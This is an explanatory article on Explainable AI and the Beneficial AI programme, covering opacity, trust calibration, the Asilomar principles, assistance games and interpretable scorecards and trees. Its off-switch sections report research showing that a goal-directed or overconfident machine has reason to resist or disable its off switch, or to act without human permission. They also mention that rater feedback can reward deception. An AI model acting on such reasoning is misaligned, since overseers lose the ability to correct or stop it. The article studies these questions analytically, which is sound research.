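# Explainable AI and Beneficial AI as responses to distrust of opaque machine learning

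## Opaque models, and what transparency, explanation and trust mean

Explainable AI is research and practice that aim to let people understand an artificial-intelligence (AI) model or how it reached its outputs. Beneficial AI is a programme, known by that name from conferences and an open letter since 2015, whose supporters want developers to build AI that serves human interests and is not merely capable. They ask whose interests a system serves, and whether anyone can find out why it failed. Explainable AI and Beneficial AI are both partly responses to distrust. Banks, hospitals and welfare offices now use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or a benefit, and often nobody can say why a model gave the answer it did.

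### How a model learns

A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, write such a model as y = f_θ(x). The input x might be the facts in a loan application, the output y a prediction that the applicant will repay, and f is the model. The symbol θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Instead of setting these by hand, the developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. To build a lending model, a bank runs the files of past borrowers through the model, computes the loss, and lets an algorithm adjust θ slightly in whatever direction lowers it, then repeats these steps many times.

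Training a loan model produces a set of numbers that did well on old cases. Nothing in the procedure makes those numbers correspond to reasons a loan officer would recognise, and the loss function rarely covers everything the bank cares about. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people start asking for interpretability when the score that training improves does not match the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to select productive workers ethically and legally, but usually nobody can write ethics or legality directly into the loss function.

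For a case small enough to check by hand, take an invented bank that scores applicants on three yes-or-no facts:

Score = 20 + 30S + 10L + 20SL + 10H

S is 1 for an applicant with a steady income, L is 1 for low debt, H is 1 for a long credit history, and each is 0 otherwise. The bank approves any score of 60 or more. The term 20SL, which statisticians call an interaction, adds 20 points only if the applicant has both a steady income and low debt. Low debt therefore adds 10 points for an applicant without a steady income and 30 for an applicant with one.

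| Steady income (S) | Low debt (L) | Long history (H) | Score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | Approve |

The example applicant has a long credit history (H=1) but lacks a steady income (S=0) and low debt (L=0). The applicant scores 30, so the bank refuses the application. Outsiders usually can't check a real lender's explanation, but this bank's formula is public, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

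### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) that people who call an algorithm opaque may be complaining about different things.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. A company or state agency keeps the workings of its model secret to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. If the invented bank kept its formula secret, the refused applicant would face a black-box model, meaning one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, even though the formula fits on one line. The worry about gaming has some basis. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more than before, which does not make them any more able to repay. But he also reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO and the credit bureau Experian offer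 guides to raising one's score, so fear of gaming has not stopped the industry from disclosing a fair amount.

Now suppose the bank publishes its formula. An applicant who doesn't know what an interaction term is still cannot tell what paying off a debt would achieve. The obstacle is now a lack of technical knowledge, which further disclosure won't remove. A plain-language explanation might remove it, or an adviser might read the formula for the applicant.

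The hard case, which motivates most of the technical research, is a model too complex for even its makers to understand. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and a large one can have billions of parameters. Its engineers can print them all and still be unable to explain why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between optimisation over many dimensions at once and human-scale reasoning.

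Lipton argues that older methods can be opaque too, not just neural networks. Much of the difficulty in understanding a model comes from its size, whatever its type, so a linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

The cause of the opacity matters because a remedy for one cause does not fix another. A law that forces a bank to publish its source code ends the secrecy, but a billion-parameter model remains as hard to understand as before. Explanation software does not help an applicant whose bank will not share the results.

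### What the terms cover

Writers on the subject use its terms loosely. Lipton complained that researchers called some models interpretable and others not, without defining "interpretable" in their papers, and concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas.

In policy, transparency usually means disclosing information about a system, its data, its use and its makers, whether or not anyone explains individual outputs. A bank is transparent to a degree if it announces that it scores applicants by computer, lists the data it buys and names its software supplier, but an applicant it refuses may still not know why. Lipton uses the word more narrowly to mean an understanding of a model's mechanism, which is closer to interpretability.

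An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can read how it computes its output. Lipton's strictest test, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula passes easily. A looser test, decomposability, requires only that each part have an intuitive meaning, as "30 points for a steady income" does. Lipton warns that intuitive weights can mislead. For example, whether vaccination appears to go with a higher or a lower risk of flu can depend on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton also considers algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but when Lipton wrote, nobody could offer a comparable guarantee for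 deep neural networks.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. It might be a sentence, a heat map of the parts of a scan that most affected the output, or a few similar past cases. People explain their own decisions in much the same way. A doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis, and nobody expects a description of the brain activity behind it, so Lipton thinks post-hoc explanations can be informative without revealing a model's mechanism.

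Explanations can also be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Suppose the bank's explanation software attributes the refusal to a poor credit history. Most people would believe this, but it is false, because the applicant's long credit history added 10 points and was the only thing in their favour. A faithful explanation would cite the missing income and the debt. Here the error is easy to see from the formula. A network with billions of parameters can't be checked this way, so a believable but false explanation could go unnoticed for a long time.

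Accountability is an arrangement in which an identifiable party must answer for a system's outcomes and can face consequences. None of the above guarantees it. The bank could publish its formula and explain the refusal faithfully, yet still give the applicant nobody to appeal to. Conversely, a court could fine a lender for discrimination without understanding its model. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found that the documents it surveyed rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Some assign responsibility to developers, others to designers, institutions or industry, and they disagree about whether an AI system itself should be held accountable as a person would be.

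### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Developers want to find faults. One image-recognition system from 2017 identified pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to accompany them, a method that fails when the tag is missing. The system can still score highly in testing if the test pictures carry the tag too.

People who act on a model's output have a different problem, which is knowing when to overrule it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes intelligence analysts who must decide which recommendations to pursue from systems that often raise false alarms. The overall error rate is not enough to guide them because, as Lipton observes, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does little harm if the model errs mostly on cases that people also get wrong, but someone should keep watching if it fails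 on cases that a person would have got right.

The loan applicant wants to know what to change, or on what grounds to object. Lipton argues that to support an objection, an explanation must make claims that could be shown to be false and offer some way to revise the decision if they are. An explanation that merely placates the applicant does neither. The loan officer fears a default, while the applicant fears being refused a loan he or she deserves, or being charged a higher interest rate on it, so one explanation may well not serve both.

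Regulators and auditors usually care about patterns over thousands of decisions, such as whether a lender turns down one ethnic group more often than the applicants' finances warrant. Even a perfect explanation of a single refusal is little help in detecting such patterns. Jobin and colleagues found that, among proposals for achieving transparency, those for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while those for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

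### Trust and trustworthiness

Advocates of explanation often say that it increases trust. That would be a poor goal on its own, since swindlers also try to gain people's trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes trust, an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of whoever is trusted. Either can exist without the other. Toreini and colleagues apply this distinction to machine learning, treating trust as a response to a technology and trustworthiness as a matter of the technology's own qualities.

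Philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. By that standard, people can arguably rely on a credit-scoring formula but not trust it, because it has no goodwill towards them. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, avoid much of this dispute by limiting their account to systems to which users attribute intentions. They define trust in relation to a "contract", a statement of what the system should do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they believe it is capable of keeping it and accept vulnerability to its actions, so trust requires the person to perceive some risk. The contract has to be explicit because a model that keeps one may break another. A lender's model, for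 example, can predict repayment well and still discriminate by race. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on the same idea and treats the whole set of such contracts as a system's "trustworthiness profile".

People can also trust a good system for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user won over by a polished interface. The model may also be excellent, perhaps because a large budget paid for both, but the user would have trusted it just as much if it were terrible. They call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring users' trust before and after making the model worse. If trust does not change, it was unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

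The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. An explanation can therefore succeed by making people trust a model less. It can also make a poor model usable. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. If an explanation reveals the groups for which the model is usually right, users can rely on it for those groups and ignore it elsewhere, even though its accuracy has not changed.

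Explanation is only one route to warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, or because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses, which they call extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's real reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, so a layperson with no such idea cannot gain this kind of trust from even the most readable model. Extrinsic trust rests on testing, so it is warranted only to the extent that the test cases resemble the cases the model will face later. Much of the disagreement over whether opaque models are acceptable is about how far a good record can replace an explanation.

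### From MYCIN to DARPA's programme

Early AI systems were easier to explain because people had written their rules. MYCIN, an early 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-coded rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha note that a trace of inference steps is faithful, but that users did not find a summary of a system's inner workings a sufficient explanation. They also note that these early systems were too brittle for the complexity of the real world. The methods that replaced these systems, especially deep neural networks, performed far better but were opaque.

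DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and launched it in May 2017. The programme ran until 2021 in two phases, of 18 and 30 months. Eleven teams worked on models and on interfaces for presenting explanations, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The last requirement is demanding because an explanation of one past decision may not help users predict the next. DARPA's stated goal was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" implies calibrated trust, which DARPA planned to test for in experiments with users.

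The agency assumed some tension between performance and explainability, and it backed three strategies for easing it:

- Deep explanation alters neural networks so that they learn more explainable internal features or generate explanations alongside their answers. Researchers could, for instance, extend methods for captioning images and train a second network to produce the explanations.
- Interpretable models come from techniques that learn a more structured or causal form from the start, such as lists of if-then rules.
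- Model induction treats any existing model as a black box. The method feeds it varied inputs, records the outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

For the invented bank, model induction would mean submitting made-up applications and fitting a rule to the decisions. Its practical advantage is that it works on a model nobody can open. Its weakness is that the fitted rule only approximates the model. A rule that gave low debt a fixed number of points, for example, would miss the interaction between debt and income, so the explanation would be unfaithful for some applicants even if the rule predicted most decisions correctly.

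By the time DARPA's teams were at work, many kinds of organisation were issuing principles for AI, among them the Asilomar principles that came out of the Beneficial AI conferences. Jobin and colleagues collected 84 such documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73, ahead of justice and fairness in 68 and responsibility in 60. The transparency category included explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, so a document could count even if it only asked companies to publish their source code or say when they use AI. The figure therefore does not show that 73 organisations wanted reasons for individual decisions. Trust appeared in 28 of the documents. Several of the organisations behind those 28, especially in the private sector, wanted to foster trust, while a smaller number argued that public trust in AI may weaken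 scrutiny of the companies that produce it.

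## What Beneficial AI asks of a system, and how it would be built

Supporters of Beneficial AI start from the problem that even a fully explained loan formula can treat people badly. They want developers to decide what a system is for and keep it to that purpose. In their founding documents, explanation matters mostly as a way to find out what went wrong.

### The 2015 letter and its research agenda

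The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the resulting letter on 11 January. Four days later, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's aims, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

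*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, observed that AI research had mostly concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommended more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, by which it meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed, including the founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Signing committed them to little, since the letter only calls for research.

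The detail is in a longer paper with the same title. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the technical work by the ways a system can fail:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
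- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Russell and his co-authors illustrate a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. An engineer could verify perfectly that the robot meets its specification, but the specification is wrong because it should have required a clean floor. They admit that no proof can rule out such mistakes, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check a specification against. They also did not expect designers to write everything down in advance. Even a literal encoding of the law was far beyond the engineering of the time, and it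 would have worked badly because legislators write laws for people who will apply them flexibly.

### What the Asilomar principles require

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants developed 23 principles. Four of them bear most directly on distrust of opaque systems. Their wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), and the last column applies them to the invented bank.

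| Principle | Requirement | What it would mean for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Failure transparency | When a system has done harm, people must be able to discover the reason | Someone must be able to find out why the bank wrongly refused an applicant, but nobody has to tell the applicant |
| 8. Judicial transparency | An autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority" | Nothing, because a loan decision is not a judicial one |
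| 9. Responsibility | Designers and builders of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, misuse and actions, with a responsibility and opportunity to shape them | The formula's authors, if it counts as advanced AI at all, share moral responsibility for its effects |
| 10. Value alignment | Designers should build highly autonomous systems so that people can be assured that their goals and behaviour align with human values throughout their operation | Very little, because a fixed formula is not highly autonomous |

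These demands are narrower than their titles suggest. Principle 7 applies only after harm, and it does not specify who investigates, how quickly, or who is told the result. A developer might satisfy it with good records and no explanation software. Principle 8 calls for an explanation only in judicial decisions, and the explanation has to be one that an authority can audit, which a defendant may not be able to follow. Principle 9 gives designers and builders a moral stake in outcomes but does not make them answerable for those outcomes, and it omits the organisations that buy a system and use it on people.

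Within weeks of the conference, Hibbard (2017) complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that principles 7 and 8 were "much too narrow". He expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to perceive, so he wanted transparency about the purposes and means of such systems. His objection seems right, particularly about principle 7, since people won't investigate a harm they haven't noticed.

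The following year an expert committee tried to reduce lists like this one to a common core. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared the Asilomar principles with five other documents, including one from a European Commission advisory group and one from a British House of Lords committee. Most of the 47 principles in the six documents fitted under the four that medical ethicists already use: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy and justice. The committee added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability). *AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, a summary from Atomium-EISMD, the organisation behind the project, justifies the addition on the grounds that AI raises new ethical challenges that medical ethics did not have to cover.

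Floridi and colleagues wanted AI systems to be both intelligible and accountable because they feared a "black box" mentality, in which people regard a system as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond human control, so nobody takes responsibility for what it does. Their everyday examples are automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness. A bank that published its formula but gave applicants nobody to complain to would fail their principle of explicability. Because one word covers both demands, an organisation can meet only the easier one and still claim to be explicable.

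### A machine that starts out uncertain

Under Principle 10, systems should align with human values, but the principle doesn't cover how to build them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the research priorities, proposed three principles for doing so in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

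The older technique for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches someone act, assumes the person is acting more or less optimally, and infers the goals that would explain the actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in using this technique to align a machine. The first is that a robot that watches its owner every morning could learn to want coffee itself, when it ought to learn that its owner wants coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of serving the human's goals. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that the person acts optimally. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot that is watching, and a good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are.

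They therefore modelled the problem as a game for two cooperating players, a human and a robot. Researchers also call it an assistance game. At each step t the world is in some state s_t, the human takes an action a^H_t, and the robot takes an action a^R_t. Both players then receive the same reward, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ). Here θ stands for the human's preferences, and only the human knows it. The robot begins with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it as it watches. The two players together try to maximise

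E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) ],

the expected total reward, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the robot's payoff is the human's payoff, it pays the robot to learn and the human to teach, although nobody has programmed either as a goal.

An example from the same paper shows why teaching matters. A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human barely prefers paperclips, and the robot starts by treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is above 0.5, takes the average of the remaining values, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to the human.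 If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does best by acting against their immediate preference so that the robot learns what they value.

In Beneficial AI, most explanations go from the human to the machine. The case for Explainable AI, in which the machine explains itself to the human, arises when the human has to decide whether to let the machine act.

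### The off-switch game

A machine that has a fixed goal and can plan has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This holds whatever the goal is, even if the machine has no survival instinct.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about human preferences removes the problem. The robot in the game can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know what the action is worth to them.

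Suppose the action is worth +40 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The averages are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 24 − 20 = 4.
- Waiting for a human who is always correct: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24.
- Switching itself off: 0.

Waiting is better by 20, which is the average loss that the human's veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as information about the action. The robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, which could also switch it off, because lightning doesn't strike more often when the action is bad.

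People make mistakes, though. Let the human err with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. They then allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

24(1 − e) − 20e = 24 − 44e.

Waiting for the human is better than acting at once, which is worth 4, only while the human's error rate, e, is below 20/44, or about 0.45. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot would serve that person better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let its passenger switch it off.

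A single error rate is a simplification, since in their own model people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Neither paper models explanations, so their role here is an inference from this arithmetic. In this example, an explanation is valuable to the extent that it lowers e, the human's error rate. Cutting e from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the value of waiting from 10.8 to 19.6. An explanation that leaves e unchanged adds no value, even if people like it, and one that persuades them to approve bad actions does harm. Experiments are needed to find out whether real explanations lower people's error rates.

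### When the machine is confident, or knows more

The robot's willingness to wait also depends on how sure it is. Keeping the same payoffs of +40 and −50 but changing the probability that the action is good gives these results:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for an always-correct human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 24 | 45% |
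| 0.80 | 22 | 32 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 35.5 | 38 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 1% |

A robot that is 99% confident overrides anyone who is wrong in much more than 1% of decisions, which would include almost everyone. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because a machine that keeps learning about human preferences should become more confident, and so less willing to defer.

A machine that is justifiably 99% sure does little harm by acting, but it runs the same calculation when its confidence is misplaced. If it computes 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.6, it acts, which yields an average of 4, whereas waiting for a human with a 10% error rate would have yielded 19.6. Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and more doubt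 than that made it less useful. They concluded that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. The safety of the off switch therefore depends on how well the machine estimates its own uncertainty. The researchers also note that a robot with another source of information about what people want may have a reason to disable the switch first and consult that source afterwards.

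The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

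| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the assistant shares the user's goals exactly and the user is perfectly rational, the assistant does best by sometimes acting without permission.

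The answer changes if the assistant can tell the user which code it has. The user then approves only the two matching combinations, the average rises to 2, and the assistant loses nothing by always asking. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. This is about as close as the literature on assistance games comes to a formal argument for explanation, although the assistant here communicates a fact and does not explain its reasoning.

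Partial communication is less reassuring, because letting the AI say more can make it less deferential. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message turns an AI that always waits into one that almost never does, although the extra message never lowers the best achievable payoff. A short summary of a complex model's reasoning is partial communication, so better summaries won't necessarily make a machine more deferential.

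### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method for solving larger ones, but describes aligning a machine with human values in the real world as still far off.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human has a plan of a house, and the assistant, which can't see the plan, has to infer it from what the human builds. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their system uses a neural network to predict rewards and the human's next actions, then searches ahead through possible moves.

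They first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human on houses that had not appeared in training. Working alone, the simulated human completed about 71% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant's help, it needed 158 to complete about 80%, and the assistant built 27% of the house. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that contributed nothing. The researchers think it learned early in training that placing blocks was usually a mistake and stopped building. In a study with real players, the AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

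Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as a possible replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Because raters can be fooled, this can reward deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's true goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling anyone.

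The Minecraft experiment shows that assistance games can be scaled up to some extent. It is weaker evidence against the objection that human preferences are too hard to infer, because each player had a definite plan and the researchers could score success by counting blocks. Most human preferences are less clearly defined, and as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016, many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Someone who takes out an expensive loan may enjoy risk, may have misread the terms, or may have had no other way to pay the rent. To tell these apart, a machine needs an accurate model of how people make mistakes, and Laidlaw and colleagues themselves warn that an assistant which misunderstands people may perform badly with them. Russell's supporters can reply that the machine can stay uncertain and ask. This works well when people know what they want and have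 time to answer.

### Beneficial for whom

The human in these games is usually one person. A loan decision involves at least two parties, the lender and the applicant, whose interests differ. A machine that learned the lender's preferences perfectly would serve the lender very well but might harm applicants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending their model to groups of people with competing objectives, but left that work to others.

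The Asilomar principles also don't help to decide cases in which one group gains and another loses. They call for AI that will "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and for superintelligence developed for all humanity rather than for one state or organisation. A formal model does have the advantage that its designers must write down whose reward counts, a choice that a loan formula hides. But writing the choice down doesn't make it fair, and the people who lose by it may never see it.

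### Principles without enforcement

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, makes the best-known case against relying on ethical principles alone. Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient duties. They also have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can punish them. He argues that AI developers have nothing comparable. The comparison is especially awkward for AI4People, which took four of its five principles from medical ethics without the institutions that make them effective in hospitals.

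Floridi and colleagues attached 20 recommendations to their principles, many of them for governments, and wrote that public acceptance of AI depends partly on accessible mechanisms for regulation and redress. Principles can also influence politicians. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recites the Asilomar list in full, but it is a resolution, not a statute, and creates no duties that an injured person could enforce.

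By 2026 the movement's founders were asking for much more than research. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It followed in March 2026 with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in which a coalition demanded that AI serve humanity and not the reverse.

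Developers and the American government have preferred voluntary commitments. At the White House in July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their systems before release, and to report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limitations. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, so they do not meet Mittelstadt's objection about enforcement.

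## Models that people can read directly

A company can promise to test its system and publish the results while the system itself stays as opaque as before. A bank or hospital can avoid the problem by choosing a model simple enough for people to read, which then needs no separate explanation software. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the usual way to build one. Training still lowers the loss, but the developers add a penalty for complexity, so the algorithm looks for the model with the smallest value of

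loss + C × complexity.

In a decision tree, complexity might be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives an answer. If the loss is the share of cases the tree gets wrong and C is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding. Developers can also impose fixed rules, such as requiring that the predicted risk of death never fall with age.

Lipton proposed three tests of readability, which concern the whole calculation, its parts and the training procedure, and noted that people pass none of them. A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, each question in a decision tree with 1,000 leaves may be clear while the whole tree is too big to hold in mind.

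*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts current models under the same three headings, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a reader can simulate them. But its third test is easier to pass than Lipton's, because it only requires that people can scrutinise the calculation from input to output, and leaves out training.

### Scorecards

A scorecard gives a few points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A doctor sends the patient for testing if the total is above 1.

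| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | +4 |
| High blood pressure | +4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | +2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | +2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she goes for testing. Without high blood pressure, she would score −2 and not be tested. Anyone can do this sum without a computer and work out what would change the result.

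Choosing good whole numbers is difficult because rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model can discard useful information. If two weights are 5.3 and 6.1 and many others are around 0.3, rounding turns all the small ones into zero, even though together they may matter a great deal. Newer methods such as RiskSLIM search for the best whole numbers directly. Hospitals use a RiskSLIM scorecard in intensive care to help decide how to treat critically ill patients. In 2021, this kind of search took up to an hour for a dataset with thousands of cases and tens of inputs.

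The invented bank could replace its formula with a scorecard that gives 2 points for a steady income, 1 for low debt and 1 for a long credit history. The bank would approve anyone with 3 or more points. This produces the same decision as the original formula for all eight kinds of applicant, without the interaction term. It loses some information, because applicants who scored 60 and 80 under the old formula would both score 3. That would matter if the bank also used the score to set interest rates.

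### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. The bank's policy fits in four lines:

1. If the applicant has no steady income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is low, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the credit history is long, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The example applicant fails at the first line. A decision tree works the same way, except that either answer can lead to another question, so it suits cases where the right second question depends on the first answer.

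The standard way to build a tree, used by the CART algorithm since the 1980s, is to pick the question that best separates the cases at the top, then do the same within each branch. CART never revisits an early question that turned out to be a poor choice. GOSDT, a newer algorithm, searches for the tree with the best balance of errors and leaves. Rudin and colleagues compare the two on a classic benchmark called Monk 2. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 69.4% of the test cases correctly, while GOSDT's had 9 leaves and classified 73.2% correctly. The comparison covers only one small dataset, but it shows that a tree can be both larger and less accurate than it needs to be.

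The search is slow because the number of possible trees grows very rapidly as inputs are added. By 2021, the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. A numerical input such as age makes the search much harder, since every possible cut-off ("over 50?", "over 51?") becomes another yes-or-no input.

### One curve for each input

Generalized additive models handle numbers like age better. They have the form

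g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn).

E[y] is the expected outcome, for example a patient's probability of dying, and b is a starting value. Each f is a curve that gives the points for every value of one input. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a few flat steps, each worth a whole number of points.

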